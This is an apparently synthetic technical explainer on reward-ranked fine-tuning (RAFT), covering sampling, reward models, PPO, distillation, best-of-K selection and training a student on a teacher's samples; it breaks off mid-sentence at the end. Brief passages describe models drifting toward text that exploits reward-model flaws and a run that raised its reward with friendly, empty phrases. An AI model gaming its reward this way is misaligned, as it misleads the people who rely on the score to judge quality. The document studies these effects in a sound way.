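# Off-policy reward-ranked fine-tuning: training one model on the best-scored samples of a larger model

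## Background: sampling, scoring and fine-tuning a language model

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a method for improving a language model using a scoring function. A model produces several answers to each prompt, the scoring function ranks them, and fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the best one. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *RAFT*, mainly as a way for a model to learn from its own best answers, but the answers can also come from another model. In the off-policy version, a separate teacher model, usually a larger one, supplies the answers, and the model being trained is called the student.

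Most of the parts are older than the method.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate an answer, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

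$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, it will produce that exact answer 36% of the time. Given a prompt, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over all possible answers. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, which is where the terms on-policy and off-policy come from.

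Because generation is a random draw, the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. How different depends on the sampling temperature. Before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a raw score $z_k$ for each candidate token $k$, and the sampler converts the scores like this:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Take two candidate tokens with raw scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the sampler picks the first token 88% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. Near zero the sampler picks the top token every time, so ten draws give ten copies of one answer. That would be useless for a method that picks the best of several answers, and temperature is accordingly one of only four settings that Dong and colleagues list for RAFT.

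Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the distribution itself. It takes prompts with given answers and adjusts the model's weights so that those answers become more probable, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the three-token answer above, the loss is $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1.02. If an update raises the probability of the whole answer to 0.6, the loss drops to 0.51. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of raw text, uses the same loss. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two practical differences in SFT. The trainer leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to answer questions and not to predict them. The steps are also much smaller. OLMo 2, an open model family, used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. SFT still has a large effect on behaviour.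 Asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned one answers that it is Paris.

The formula is the same whether a person, the student or some other model wrote the answer. It also has no term for bad answers. Raising the probability of one answer must lower the probability of others, since the probabilities sum to one, but SFT does not aim that reduction at bad answers. The model learns to reproduce whatever is in the dataset, good or bad.

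Strong models already write much of this data. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples were the state of the art. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2, uses about a million instruction examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert judges that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones at this stage, because strong models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems.

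### Reward models and verifiers

Choosing the best of several answers requires a way to score them. For open-ended requests, this is usually a reward model trained on human comparisons. Dong and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset, which has 112,000 training examples, each with a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In one example, a user wants to get a girlfriend to cook more. In the chosen answer, the assistant suggests telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking and appreciates the work behind it. In the rejected answer, the assistant asks whether the user has considered "making an effort to create more harmonious interactions".

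A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to human choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If the person preferred the higher-scored answer, the loss is 0.20 and the weights change little. If the person preferred the lower-scored answer, the loss is 1.70, and the update raises that answer's score and lowers the other's.

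The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so the model learns to rank answers to a single prompt and has little basis for comparing answers to different prompts.

A reward model predicts human choices imperfectly. The three-billion-parameter reward model that Dong and colleagues trained agreed with the human choice on 75.48% of held-out pairs, against 68% for GPT-J-6B, an older and larger model. Human choices are noisy, so 100% agreement was not achievable, but disagreement on about one pair in four is a lot for a model used to choose what another model will imitate.

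Some tasks allow a firmer test by a verifier, an automatic check that marks an answer right or wrong. For example, a program can compare the final number in a maths solution with the known result, or run unit tests on code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to call a weather service before telling a user whether to bring an umbrella to Leiden. The verifier checks that the call is well-formed, that its arguments match the request and that the final advice fits the forecast. The pipeline discards any attempt that fails.

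A verdict of "right" from a verifier means the same thing for every prompt, whereas a reward model's score of 2.0 does not. A verifier can also reject every answer to a prompt, while a ranking always has a top entry, even when all the answers are poor. However, a verifier needs a task with a checkable result, and if it checks only the final answer, it will pass a solution that reached that answer through faulty reasoning or luck.

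The terminology is not settled. The paper that introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, used "verifier" for a trained model that predicts whether a solution is correct. Lambert classifies such models as outcome reward models, which seems the better label, because a learned predictor of correctness can be wrong in ways that a comparison with the known answer cannot.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

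The established way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and RAFT was developed as an alternative because RLHF was unstable and needed a lot of memory. OpenAI set the pattern for RLHF in 2022 with InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. The method fine-tunes a model on good answers, trains a reward model on comparisons, then uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to raise the scores that the reward model gives the first model's answers. In each round the current model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect, and PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. Once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time, a limit on each update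 stops PPO from pushing it much further. Since the reward model has flaws, training on the score alone would make the model drift towards text that exploits them. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$ and maximises the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ over the model's own answers. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The setting $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty. An answer that has become twice as probable as it was at the start loses $0.69\beta$ from its score, and an answer that the starting model would almost never have produced loses far more. Dong and colleagues point out that this method usually keeps four models in memory at once: the one in training, a frozen copy of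 the starting model, the reward model and the critic.

### On-policy and off-policy

Training is on-policy when the model learns only from answers that its current version has just produced, as in pure PPO, and off-policy when the samples come from any other source. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, to include data from the checkpoint where training started, even though the weights have since changed.

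"Off-policy" covers two very different situations. In one, the samples come from a slightly outdated copy of the same model. Large reinforcement learning systems generate answers on some processors and update weights on others. A reasoning model's answer can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, and if every update waited for the slowest answer, most of the hardware would sit idle. So the system trains on answers from a copy that is a few updates old.

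The standard correction is an importance weight, the current model's probability of an answer divided by the sampler's. Answers count for more in the update if they are more probable under the current model than under the sampler, and for less if they are less probable. The correction is mild when the sampler is a recent copy of the current model. If each token is 0.999 times as probable under the current model as under the old one, a 200-token answer gets a weight of 0.82.

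When a different model wrote the samples, the same calculation gives unusable weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that the student gives each token 0.9 times the probability the teacher gave it, which would be close agreement for two separate models. Over 200 tokens, these ratios multiply to a weight of less than one in a billion, so the answer is effectively ignored. Practical reinforcement learning systems often apply the ratio token by token and cap it. This keeps the numbers manageable when the two distributions are nearly the same, but it doesn't make the teacher's answers any more likely to have come from the student. SFT applies no weight. It raises the probability of the teacher's answer as it would that of any other, which moves the student towards a distribution that is not its own.

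Off-policy reward-ranked fine-tuning is an example of this situation in which the samples come from another model. Using samples from an outdated copy of the student raises few of the same questions, because the copy can generate almost exactly what the student can.

### Distillation

Training a student on the outputs of a stronger model is called distillation, and it comes in two forms. The original form matches probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher has a full distribution $q$ over possible next tokens, and training minimises the KL divergence between that distribution and the student's:

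$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The student thus learns both which token came next and how much probability the teacher assigned to each alternative. Trainers often apply a temperature above 1 to both distributions so that differences among the less probable tokens have more influence. This method requires the teacher's probabilities, but companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its text.

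In the other form, the teacher writes answers and the student is trained on the text alone, using SFT. Van Duijn and colleagues show how the two forms are related. If we know only the token the teacher produced, and not the rest of its distribution, the target puts probability 1 on that token and 0 on all others, and the formula above reduces to the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert traces the text-only form to Kim and Rush (2016), who wanted to match the teacher's distribution over entire sequences. That would have meant summing over exponentially many possible texts, so they replaced the distribution with a single output to which the teacher gave high probability.

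Reward-ranked fine-tuning on a teacher's samples is sequence-level distillation with a scoring step added. Kim and Rush trained the student on the teacher's most probable answer, while reward ranking selects the answer that the reward model scores highest, which may be one the teacher seldom generates. Both methods then train the student in the same way and share a well-known weakness. The student is trained to continue text that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. One response is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher grades each token.

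SFT works on answers from any source, but the source affects how much the student learns. Van Duijn and colleagues describe cases in which small students learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long, elaborate reasoning, and they recommend choosing a teacher to suit the student's current ability. The student's own samples avoid this mismatch because the student can already write them, but for the same reason even the best of them may contain little that is new to it.

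## How reward-ranked fine-tuning works, and why the samples can come from any model

RAFT runs in rounds. As Dong and colleagues define it, each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of $b$ prompts and have the model write $K$ answers to each.
2. Score all $b \times K$ answers and keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the $b$ kept answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

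The next round starts from the model produced by step 3, and the rounds continue until the average reward levels off. The selection in step 2 is called best-of-$K$ sampling. It also works without any training, since a company can draw $K$ answers to a user's question and show only the best, but this takes $K$ times the compute per question. RAFT draws the extra samples during training instead, so that a single draw is better afterwards.

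In the main experiment, the starting model was LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, which Dong and colleagues had already fine-tuned on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. They set $b$ to 2,048, tried $K$ at 8, 16 and 32, and made two passes over the kept answers in each round. With $K = 32$, the model wrote 65,536 answers per round, and they kept only 2,048. Those runs took 10 to 12 rounds, so the model wrote at least 650,000 answers and trained on fewer than 25,000. Its average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.772 to 2.294, while the human-preferred answers in the dataset averaged 1.873. Before any RAFT training, however, the best of 32 answers averaged 3.43, well above the average for a single answer from the trained model.

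The case for drawing new samples each round comes from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from a fixed dataset. A model trained this way can do about as well as the best possible policy only if the dataset covers what that policy would do. Here the best policy always gives the highest-reward answer to a prompt, and a fixed dataset is unlikely to contain that answer because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Fresh samples from an improving model should get closer to that answer. The argument supports using new and better samples, whether or not the student generates them.

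### How much a larger K helps

Suppose all rewards lie in a range of width $B$. Dong and colleagues give this bound on the average reward of the best of $K$ answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j \le K} r(x, y_j)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2}}$$

The first term on the right is the average reward of a single answer, and the second limits the gain from choosing the best of $K$ answers. This limit grows very slowly with $K$ because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Going from 8 answers to 32 raises it by 29%, and going from 32 to 128 raises it by another 18%. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer several rounds with a moderate $K$ to a single round with a very large one.

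The bound is useful only for its shape, because at $K = 8$ the second term is already $1.02B$, which is more than the full width of the range and therefore larger than any possible gain. The measured results show the same flattening. At a sampling temperature of 0.85, the final rewards were 2.180, 2.251 and 2.329 for $K$ of 8, 16 and 32. Raising $K$ from 8 to 32 added 0.15, about a tenth of what the $K = 8$ run had gained over the starting model. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

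Better samples at the start also led to only a slightly better final model. With $K = 8$, the starting model's best answers averaged 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0, but the final models scored 2.198 at 0.7 and 2.143 at 1.0. Dong and colleagues suggest that the best-of-8 answers improve over the rounds, and that training on more varied samples may help the model generalise to new prompts.

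### Ranking within a prompt or across prompts

Keeping the best answer to each prompt is local ranking. Global ranking instead compares answers to different prompts and keeps the highest scores overall. Lambert works through a small example with five prompts and four answers each, in which both rules keep five answers:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Local ranking keeps | Global ranking keeps |
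|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Global ranking has the higher average score, 0.78 against 0.76, but it drops prompt 5 and trains on prompt 3 twice. If prompt 5 is simply hard, the model gets no training on it. In Dong and colleagues' version of global ranking, the model generates one answer per prompt and the trainer keeps the top $1/K$ of the whole batch. They consider this more sample-efficient but mainly use local ranking, because a reward model's scores for different prompts are not comparable.

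Local ranking also selects the same sample if you add a constant to every score or multiply every score by the same positive number. For PPO, Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every reward so that the starting model would score about zero, which tends to make training more stable. RAFT gives the same result with or without that step.

When a verifier can check each answer, ranking can be replaced by keeping only the correct samples. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the original RAFT paper, sampled four answers to each of 1,024 maths problems per round, scored them 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and trained on the correct ones. A problem can then contribute several answers, or none if all four are wrong.

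### Training needs only the text

Step 3 takes prompts and answers as plain text. It doesn't use gradients from the sampling step or the probability the sampler gave each token. A trainer could save the kept answers to a file, shut down the sampler and fine-tune the student a month later on different hardware.

RAFT needs less memory than PPO because it can load the sampler, the reward model and the model in training one after another, whereas the PPO setup of the time kept four models loaded at once. On eight graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each, Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PPO on the 7B model, so they ran PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. RAFT trained all the weights on the same machine. They had also trained a 13B reward model that predicted human choices about six percentage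 points better than the 3B one, but it did not fit in memory with PPO, so they used the 3B model for both methods.

RAFT also trained faster than PPO in the tests. At a temperature of 1.0, RAFT took 5 hours with $K = 8$, 6.05 hours with $K = 16$ and 7.05 hours with $K = 32$, averaged over three runs. Time grew much more slowly than $K$, partly because the runs with larger $K$ needed 10 to 12 rounds, compared with 15 to 18 for $K = 8$. The fastest PPO configuration took about 8.7 hours.

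These times are weak evidence about the relative speed of the two methods in general. The runs differ in more than the algorithm, because PPO trained LoRA matrices and RAFT trained the whole model. The fastest PPO run used a KL penalty of 0.01, but Dong and colleagues list final rewards only for PPO runs with penalties of 0.05 and 0.1, so a reader cannot tell what reward the fastest run reached in its 8.7 hours. They also left PPO's generation settings at the software package's defaults. The times do show that RAFT was practical on modest hardware in 2023.

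RAFT's advantage over PPO has since shrunk somewhat. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a successor to PPO that DeepSeek introduced, samples several answers per prompt and compares each with the group's average, so it needs no critic. If a verifier replaces the reward model, only two models remain in memory, the one being trained and the frozen reference copy. Dong and colleagues also argued that PPO could not use fast generation software because its update needed the gradient record from the sampling pass. The current systems that Lambert describes use such software because they generate answers and update weights separately. However, PPO still needs the sampler's probabilities, which RAFT does not.

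### Why PPO cannot use another model's samples

PPO tries to raise the student's own average reward, and it estimates that average from answers that the student has just written. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) writes the objectives of both PPO and GRPO as averages over samples from the model's own previous version, and describes RAFT separately, as an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning methods. For each token, PPO uses an importance weight, the ratio

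$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the answer. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The advantage, $A_t$, is how much better the token turned out than the critic predicted. Clipping replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first update on a batch, because the two versions are still the same. Lambert says trainers commonly take one to four steps per batch before replacing $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the ratio usually stays close to 1.

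Now suppose a teacher wrote the answer, its probabilities go in the denominator, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the ratio starts at 0.2. If the token was good, the gradient is a fifth of its normal size, even though the student's probability for it should rise a lot. If the token was bad, the ratio is already below 0.8, so the clipped term applies, the gradient is zero, and the student does not learn to avoid the token. The gradient is also zero for a good token that the student gives 0.6 and the teacher gave 0.4, because the ratio is 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.2. Clipping is based on the assumption that any difference between the two models comes from recent training, but these two models differed from the start.

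Putting the student's own probabilities in the denominator would bring the ratios back to 1, but the batch would still consist of the teacher's answers, so its average reward would be the teacher's. The critic would also be wrong, because it is supposed to predict how well the student will do from a given point in an answer, and here the teacher wrote the rest of each answer. In practice, a commercial provider may also supply only text, without token probabilities. Two models with different vocabularies may split the same sentence into different tokens, which makes a token-by-token ratio meaningless.

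RAFT avoids these problems because it never estimates how the student's average reward would change. It only trains the student to imitate the kept text, which isn't guaranteed to improve the student's own answers.

Even with self-generated samples, leaving out the ratio has a cost. A RAFT trainer takes several update steps on each batch, so the samples are slightly out of date by the later steps. Xiong and colleagues built a variant called RAFT++ that adds PPO's ratio and clipping to the loss on the kept answers. They compared the methods on three maths benchmarks, giving average accuracy in per cent:

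| Starting model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.1 | 25.9 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO on the larger model, so the simplification loses little performance, and the correction added another 3.8 points there. The ratio helped only when combined with clipping, and without clipping the variant did worse than plain RAFT. RAFT++ also needs the sampler's probabilities, so unlike plain RAFT, it can't train on answers from a source that doesn't provide them.

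### The KL-adjusted reward

One optional part of the original method also uses probabilities. To keep the model close to its starting point, the trainer can subtract the KL penalty from RLHF, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, from each answer's reward before ranking. In RAFT the penalty affects only which answer the trainer keeps. Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 1.8, and the first has become 20 times as probable since training began, while the second's probability has not changed. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first answer's score drops by 0.3 to 1.7, so the trainer keeps the second. In the first round the current and starting models are identical, so the penalty is zero for every answer.

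The adjustment requires running every sampled answer through both the current model and the starting model. Dong and colleagues found little benefit from it. With $K = 8$, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029, and fluency hardly changed. They treat the adjustment as an option for users with a specific reason to limit drift.

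The formula assumes that the current model wrote the answers. If a teacher wrote them, the trainer can still compute the student's probabilities for the teacher's text, since that needs only the student's weights. The penalty would then favour teacher answers that have not become much more probable under the student than they were at the start. Measuring how far the teacher has drifted would require the teacher's probabilities.

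### Where the samples can come from

The source closest to the current student is an earlier checkpoint of it. A trainer can reuse that checkpoint's saved answers without generating new ones. The same model can also write better answers with more help. Dong and colleagues suggest adding instructions or worked examples to a prompt $x$ to make a longer prompt $\tilde{x}$, sampling an answer to $\tilde{x}$, and training on that answer paired with the original $x$. The student learns to answer the short prompt as if it had seen the long one. An importance weight would have to account for the change of prompt, but the SFT loss needs no adjustment. The answers can also come from a more elaborate search, such as beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable.

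The samples can also come from other models or from people. Dong and colleagues name GPT-4 and human writers as possible choices for an "expert generator", and either could supply all the answers or only some. A trainer can also pool answers from several models and use the ranking to choose among them for each prompt. Lambert notes that some implementations do this and that there are no established best practices for it. The ranking step is the same for all these sources because the reward model scores the text without any information about who wrote it.

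Dong and colleagues treated these as extensions. By default, they trained the student on its own samples, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy that collects the data improves during training. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) independently proposed a similar method, *RRHF*, in the same month, but they combined samples from different sources from the start. Their training set had six answers to each prompt: four that the model wrote before training began, plus the preferred and rejected answers from the human dataset.

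RRHF also learns from the losing answers. For each answer $y_i$, it computes $p_i$, the average log-probability per token under the model in training, and adds a ranking loss to the SFT loss on the best answer:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\ p_i - p_j)$$

If the model gives a worse answer an average log-probability per token of −1.0 and a better one −1.4, the ranking loss is 0.4, and the update raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's. Once the better answer has the higher average, the loss for that pair is zero. RRHF computes this loss from the student's own probabilities, so it can compare answers from any source without knowing the sampler's probabilities. In one test on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, removing the ranking loss lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14. That suggests the lower-scored answers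 RAFT discards are useful for training, although the same reward model both ranked the training answers and graded the result.

The experiments of Yuan and colleagues also show that the same outside answers can improve one student and make another worse. They trained three versions of LLaMA-7B on only the two human-dataset answers per prompt, and all three ended at an average reward of −1.31. This was a large improvement for the untuned LLaMA, which started at −1.89, but a loss for Alpaca, which started at −1.18, because Alpaca's own answers already scored higher than the ones it was learning to imitate. Training Alpaca on its own samples alone brought it to −1.08, and the mixed pool brought it to −1.02.

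Preparing the pool in advance also saved time. Sampling took 4 to 6 hours on eight A100 processors and training usually took another 4 to 6, while a version that kept sampling from the current model took about 30 hours to train. That version also reached a much higher reward by producing friendly, empty phrases, and Yuan and colleagues had to add a KL penalty to prevent this.

Yuan and colleagues then used RRHF to train an assistant called Wombat, with a pool drawn mostly from other models. Of the five answers to each prompt, ChatGPT wrote two, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca wrote one each. ChatGPT also rated each answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, so it was scoring its own answers against those of weaker models. Wombat started from Alpaca and trained for four hours. On 80 test questions it scored 612 in total, against 574 for an Alpaca model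 trained on ChatGPT's answers with plain SFT. In a separate comparison it lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669, which they attributed mainly to weaker logical reasoning.

### One set of samples for a family of models

Developers often release a model in several sizes because users have different needs for speed and quality. Dong and colleagues give the example of LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With RAFT, the developer can run the loop on the 70B model, save the best-scored answers from every round and fine-tune the smaller models on them, instead of sampling and scoring separately for each size. Dong and colleagues tested this on a small scale with LLaMA-7B as the teacher and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo as the student. Meta used its largest Llama 2 chat model to supply samples for the smaller ones.

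How much compute this saves depends on which models need training. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the 7B, 13B and 70B models each generate one answer, that takes 7 + 13 + 70 = 90 units. Sampling only from the 70B model takes 70 units, a saving of 22%, and the reward model scores a third as many answers. Each further size then adds only the compute for a fine-tuning run. But if the developer wants to train only the 7B and 13B models, they can generate their own samples with 20 units, while sampling from the 70B model still takes 70. Using three and a half times as much compute makes sense only if the larger model's answers are better training data.

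## What a model learns from another model's best samples

A round of RAFT moves the student towards the distribution of answers produced by drawing $K$ answers from the sampler and keeping the one with the highest reward. This distribution depends only on the sampler, the reward and $K$, so the student affects it only if it is also the sampler.

### The distribution of kept answers

Let $F(r)$ be the probability that one answer from the sampler scores $r$ or less, and $F_<(r)$ the probability that it scores strictly less. The best of $K$ answers scores $r$ or less only if all $K$ do, which has probability $F(r)^K$. Taking away the cases in which all $K$ score below $r$ leaves

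$$P(\text{kept reward} = r) = F(r)^K - F_<(r)^K$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for a reward that gives every answer a different score, so the formula also gives the probability of each answer. If several answers tie, it gives the probability of the score they share.

Any particular long answer is very improbable. For such answers, the analysis in *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) implies that keeping the best of $K$ samples multiplies the sampler's probability of an answer with reward $r$ by about $K F(r)^{K-1}$, where $F(r)$ is the fraction of the sampler's answers with reward at most $r$. With $K = 4$, the sampler's best answer becomes four times as probable, a median answer half as probable, and an answer at the 10th percentile 250 times less probable. No answer can become more than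 $K$ times as probable, since it has to appear among the $K$ draws before the trainer can keep it.

Fine-tuning on the kept answers fits the student to this distribution. Write $\mu$ for the sampler's distribution, $\mu_K$ for that of its best-of-$K$ answers and $\pi$ for the student's. The KL divergence from $\mu_K$ to $\pi$ splits into two averages:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_K \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_K}[\log \mu_K(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_K}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

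The first average does not depend on the student, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss on the kept answers. Minimising that loss therefore minimises the divergence, whichever model sampled the answers.

This divergence, the forward KL, becomes large when the kept answers include something the student almost never writes. It penalises the student much less for writing things that the kept answers don't include, so a student that can't match the target tends to spread its probability too widely. The reverse KL swaps the two distributions and favours concentrating on a few answers that are probable under the target, but estimating it requires samples from the student. When Sessa and colleagues compared the two on news summarisation with $K = 8$, students trained on the forward KL alone wrote summaries that ranked lower among the starting model's than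 those of students trained on the reverse KL or an equal mixture of both.

### How far selection moves from the sampler

Suppose the sampler never writes the same answer twice. The percentile $u$ of a random answer is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the percentile of the best of $K$ has density $K u^{K-1}$. The KL divergence of the kept answers from the sampler is the average of $\log(K u^{K-1})$ over kept answers. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/K$ there, the result is

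$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

which is 0.64 for $K = 4$ and 2.50 for $K = 32$.

Several earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. A model can write the same answer twice, so a range of percentiles may lead to one answer, and merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At best, selection always returns the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however large $K$ becomes, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, it overstates the divergence at $K = 32$ by at most 0.002.

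The bound limits how far the target can be from the model that generates the samples. When that model is the student itself, the bound also limits how far one round of training can aim to move it. But a student trained on a teacher's samples may start far from the target, and the bound does not limit that distance.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The teacher gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the student with probabilities 0.02, 0.38 and 0.60. With $K = 4$, the trainer keeps A unless none of the four samples is A. The probability of keeping A is therefore $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$ with samples from the teacher and $1 - 0.98^4 = 0.08$ with samples from the student. The table assumes that each round fits the student to its target perfectly.

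| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Student at the start | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Student after one round on teacher samples | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.58 |
| Student after one round on its own samples | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| After two rounds on its own samples | 0.28 | 0.72 | below 0.001 | 1.28 |
| After three rounds on its own samples | 0.73 | 0.27 | below 0.001 | 1.73 |

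One round of self-training more than doubles the average reward, but mostly by replacing C with B. The student rarely writes A, so A is rarely among the samples kept for training. The teacher writes A often enough to make it the most common training answer in the first round. Training on teacher samples also requires a much bigger change, because the target's divergence from the student's starting distribution is 1.99, compared with 0.49 for self-generated samples.

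Self-training catches up because its rounds compound. After one perfectly fitted round, each of the student's answers is like the best of four original answers. The best of four such answers is like the best of 16, and the third round reaches the best of 64. In general, $t$ rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-$4^t$, a rule that Sessa and colleagues state for any $K$. Rounds on a frozen teacher's samples don't compound, because the second has the same target as the first. A stays at 0.59 unless the trainer raises $K$ or improves the teacher.

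The comparison also doesn't account for compute. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, four teacher answers take about as much compute as 40 student answers. A single self-training round with $K = 40$ would target A at 0.55, so the teacher's advantage in this example nearly disappears at equal compute.

Real training falls short of perfect fitting. In the main experiment of Dong and colleagues, one perfectly fitted round would have brought the average reward to about 3.43, but ten or more real rounds brought it to only 2.294. This is partly because each round trains on only one kept answer per prompt. In the example, the first round of self-training keeps an answer other than A 92% of the time, and if it keeps B, fine-tuning can make A less probable on that prompt. The calculated probabilities are averages over many similar prompts.

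Self-training does worst when the student's probability of A is close to zero. If it is one in a million, ten perfectly fitted rounds would raise it to 0.65, because each round multiplies a small probability by about four. But a round with 65,536 answers, the largest that Dong and colleagues ran, would have only a 6% chance of containing A, and the trainer can't keep an answer that never appears. If the probability is exactly zero, no number of rounds helps. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-$K$ converges, assuming that the starting model gives every answer some probability. Teacher samples remove this obstacle, although a student that learns to reproduce A on one prompt may not learn how to find such answers on others.

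### The link to policy gradients

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the student's average reward $J$ directly. The basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, samples from the student and follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the REINFORCE gradient with the SFT gradient, which averages $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over a fixed dataset with no reward term. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers drop out of the REINFORCE gradient, leaving an SFT step on the student's own correct answers. The first SFT update after sampling is therefore a REINFORCE step, since the samples still come from the current student. The match is exact if the trainer keeps every correct answer. If it keeps only one per prompt, a prompt with one correct answer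 out of four gets the same weight as a prompt with four.

With samples from a teacher, the same gradient needs an importance weight:

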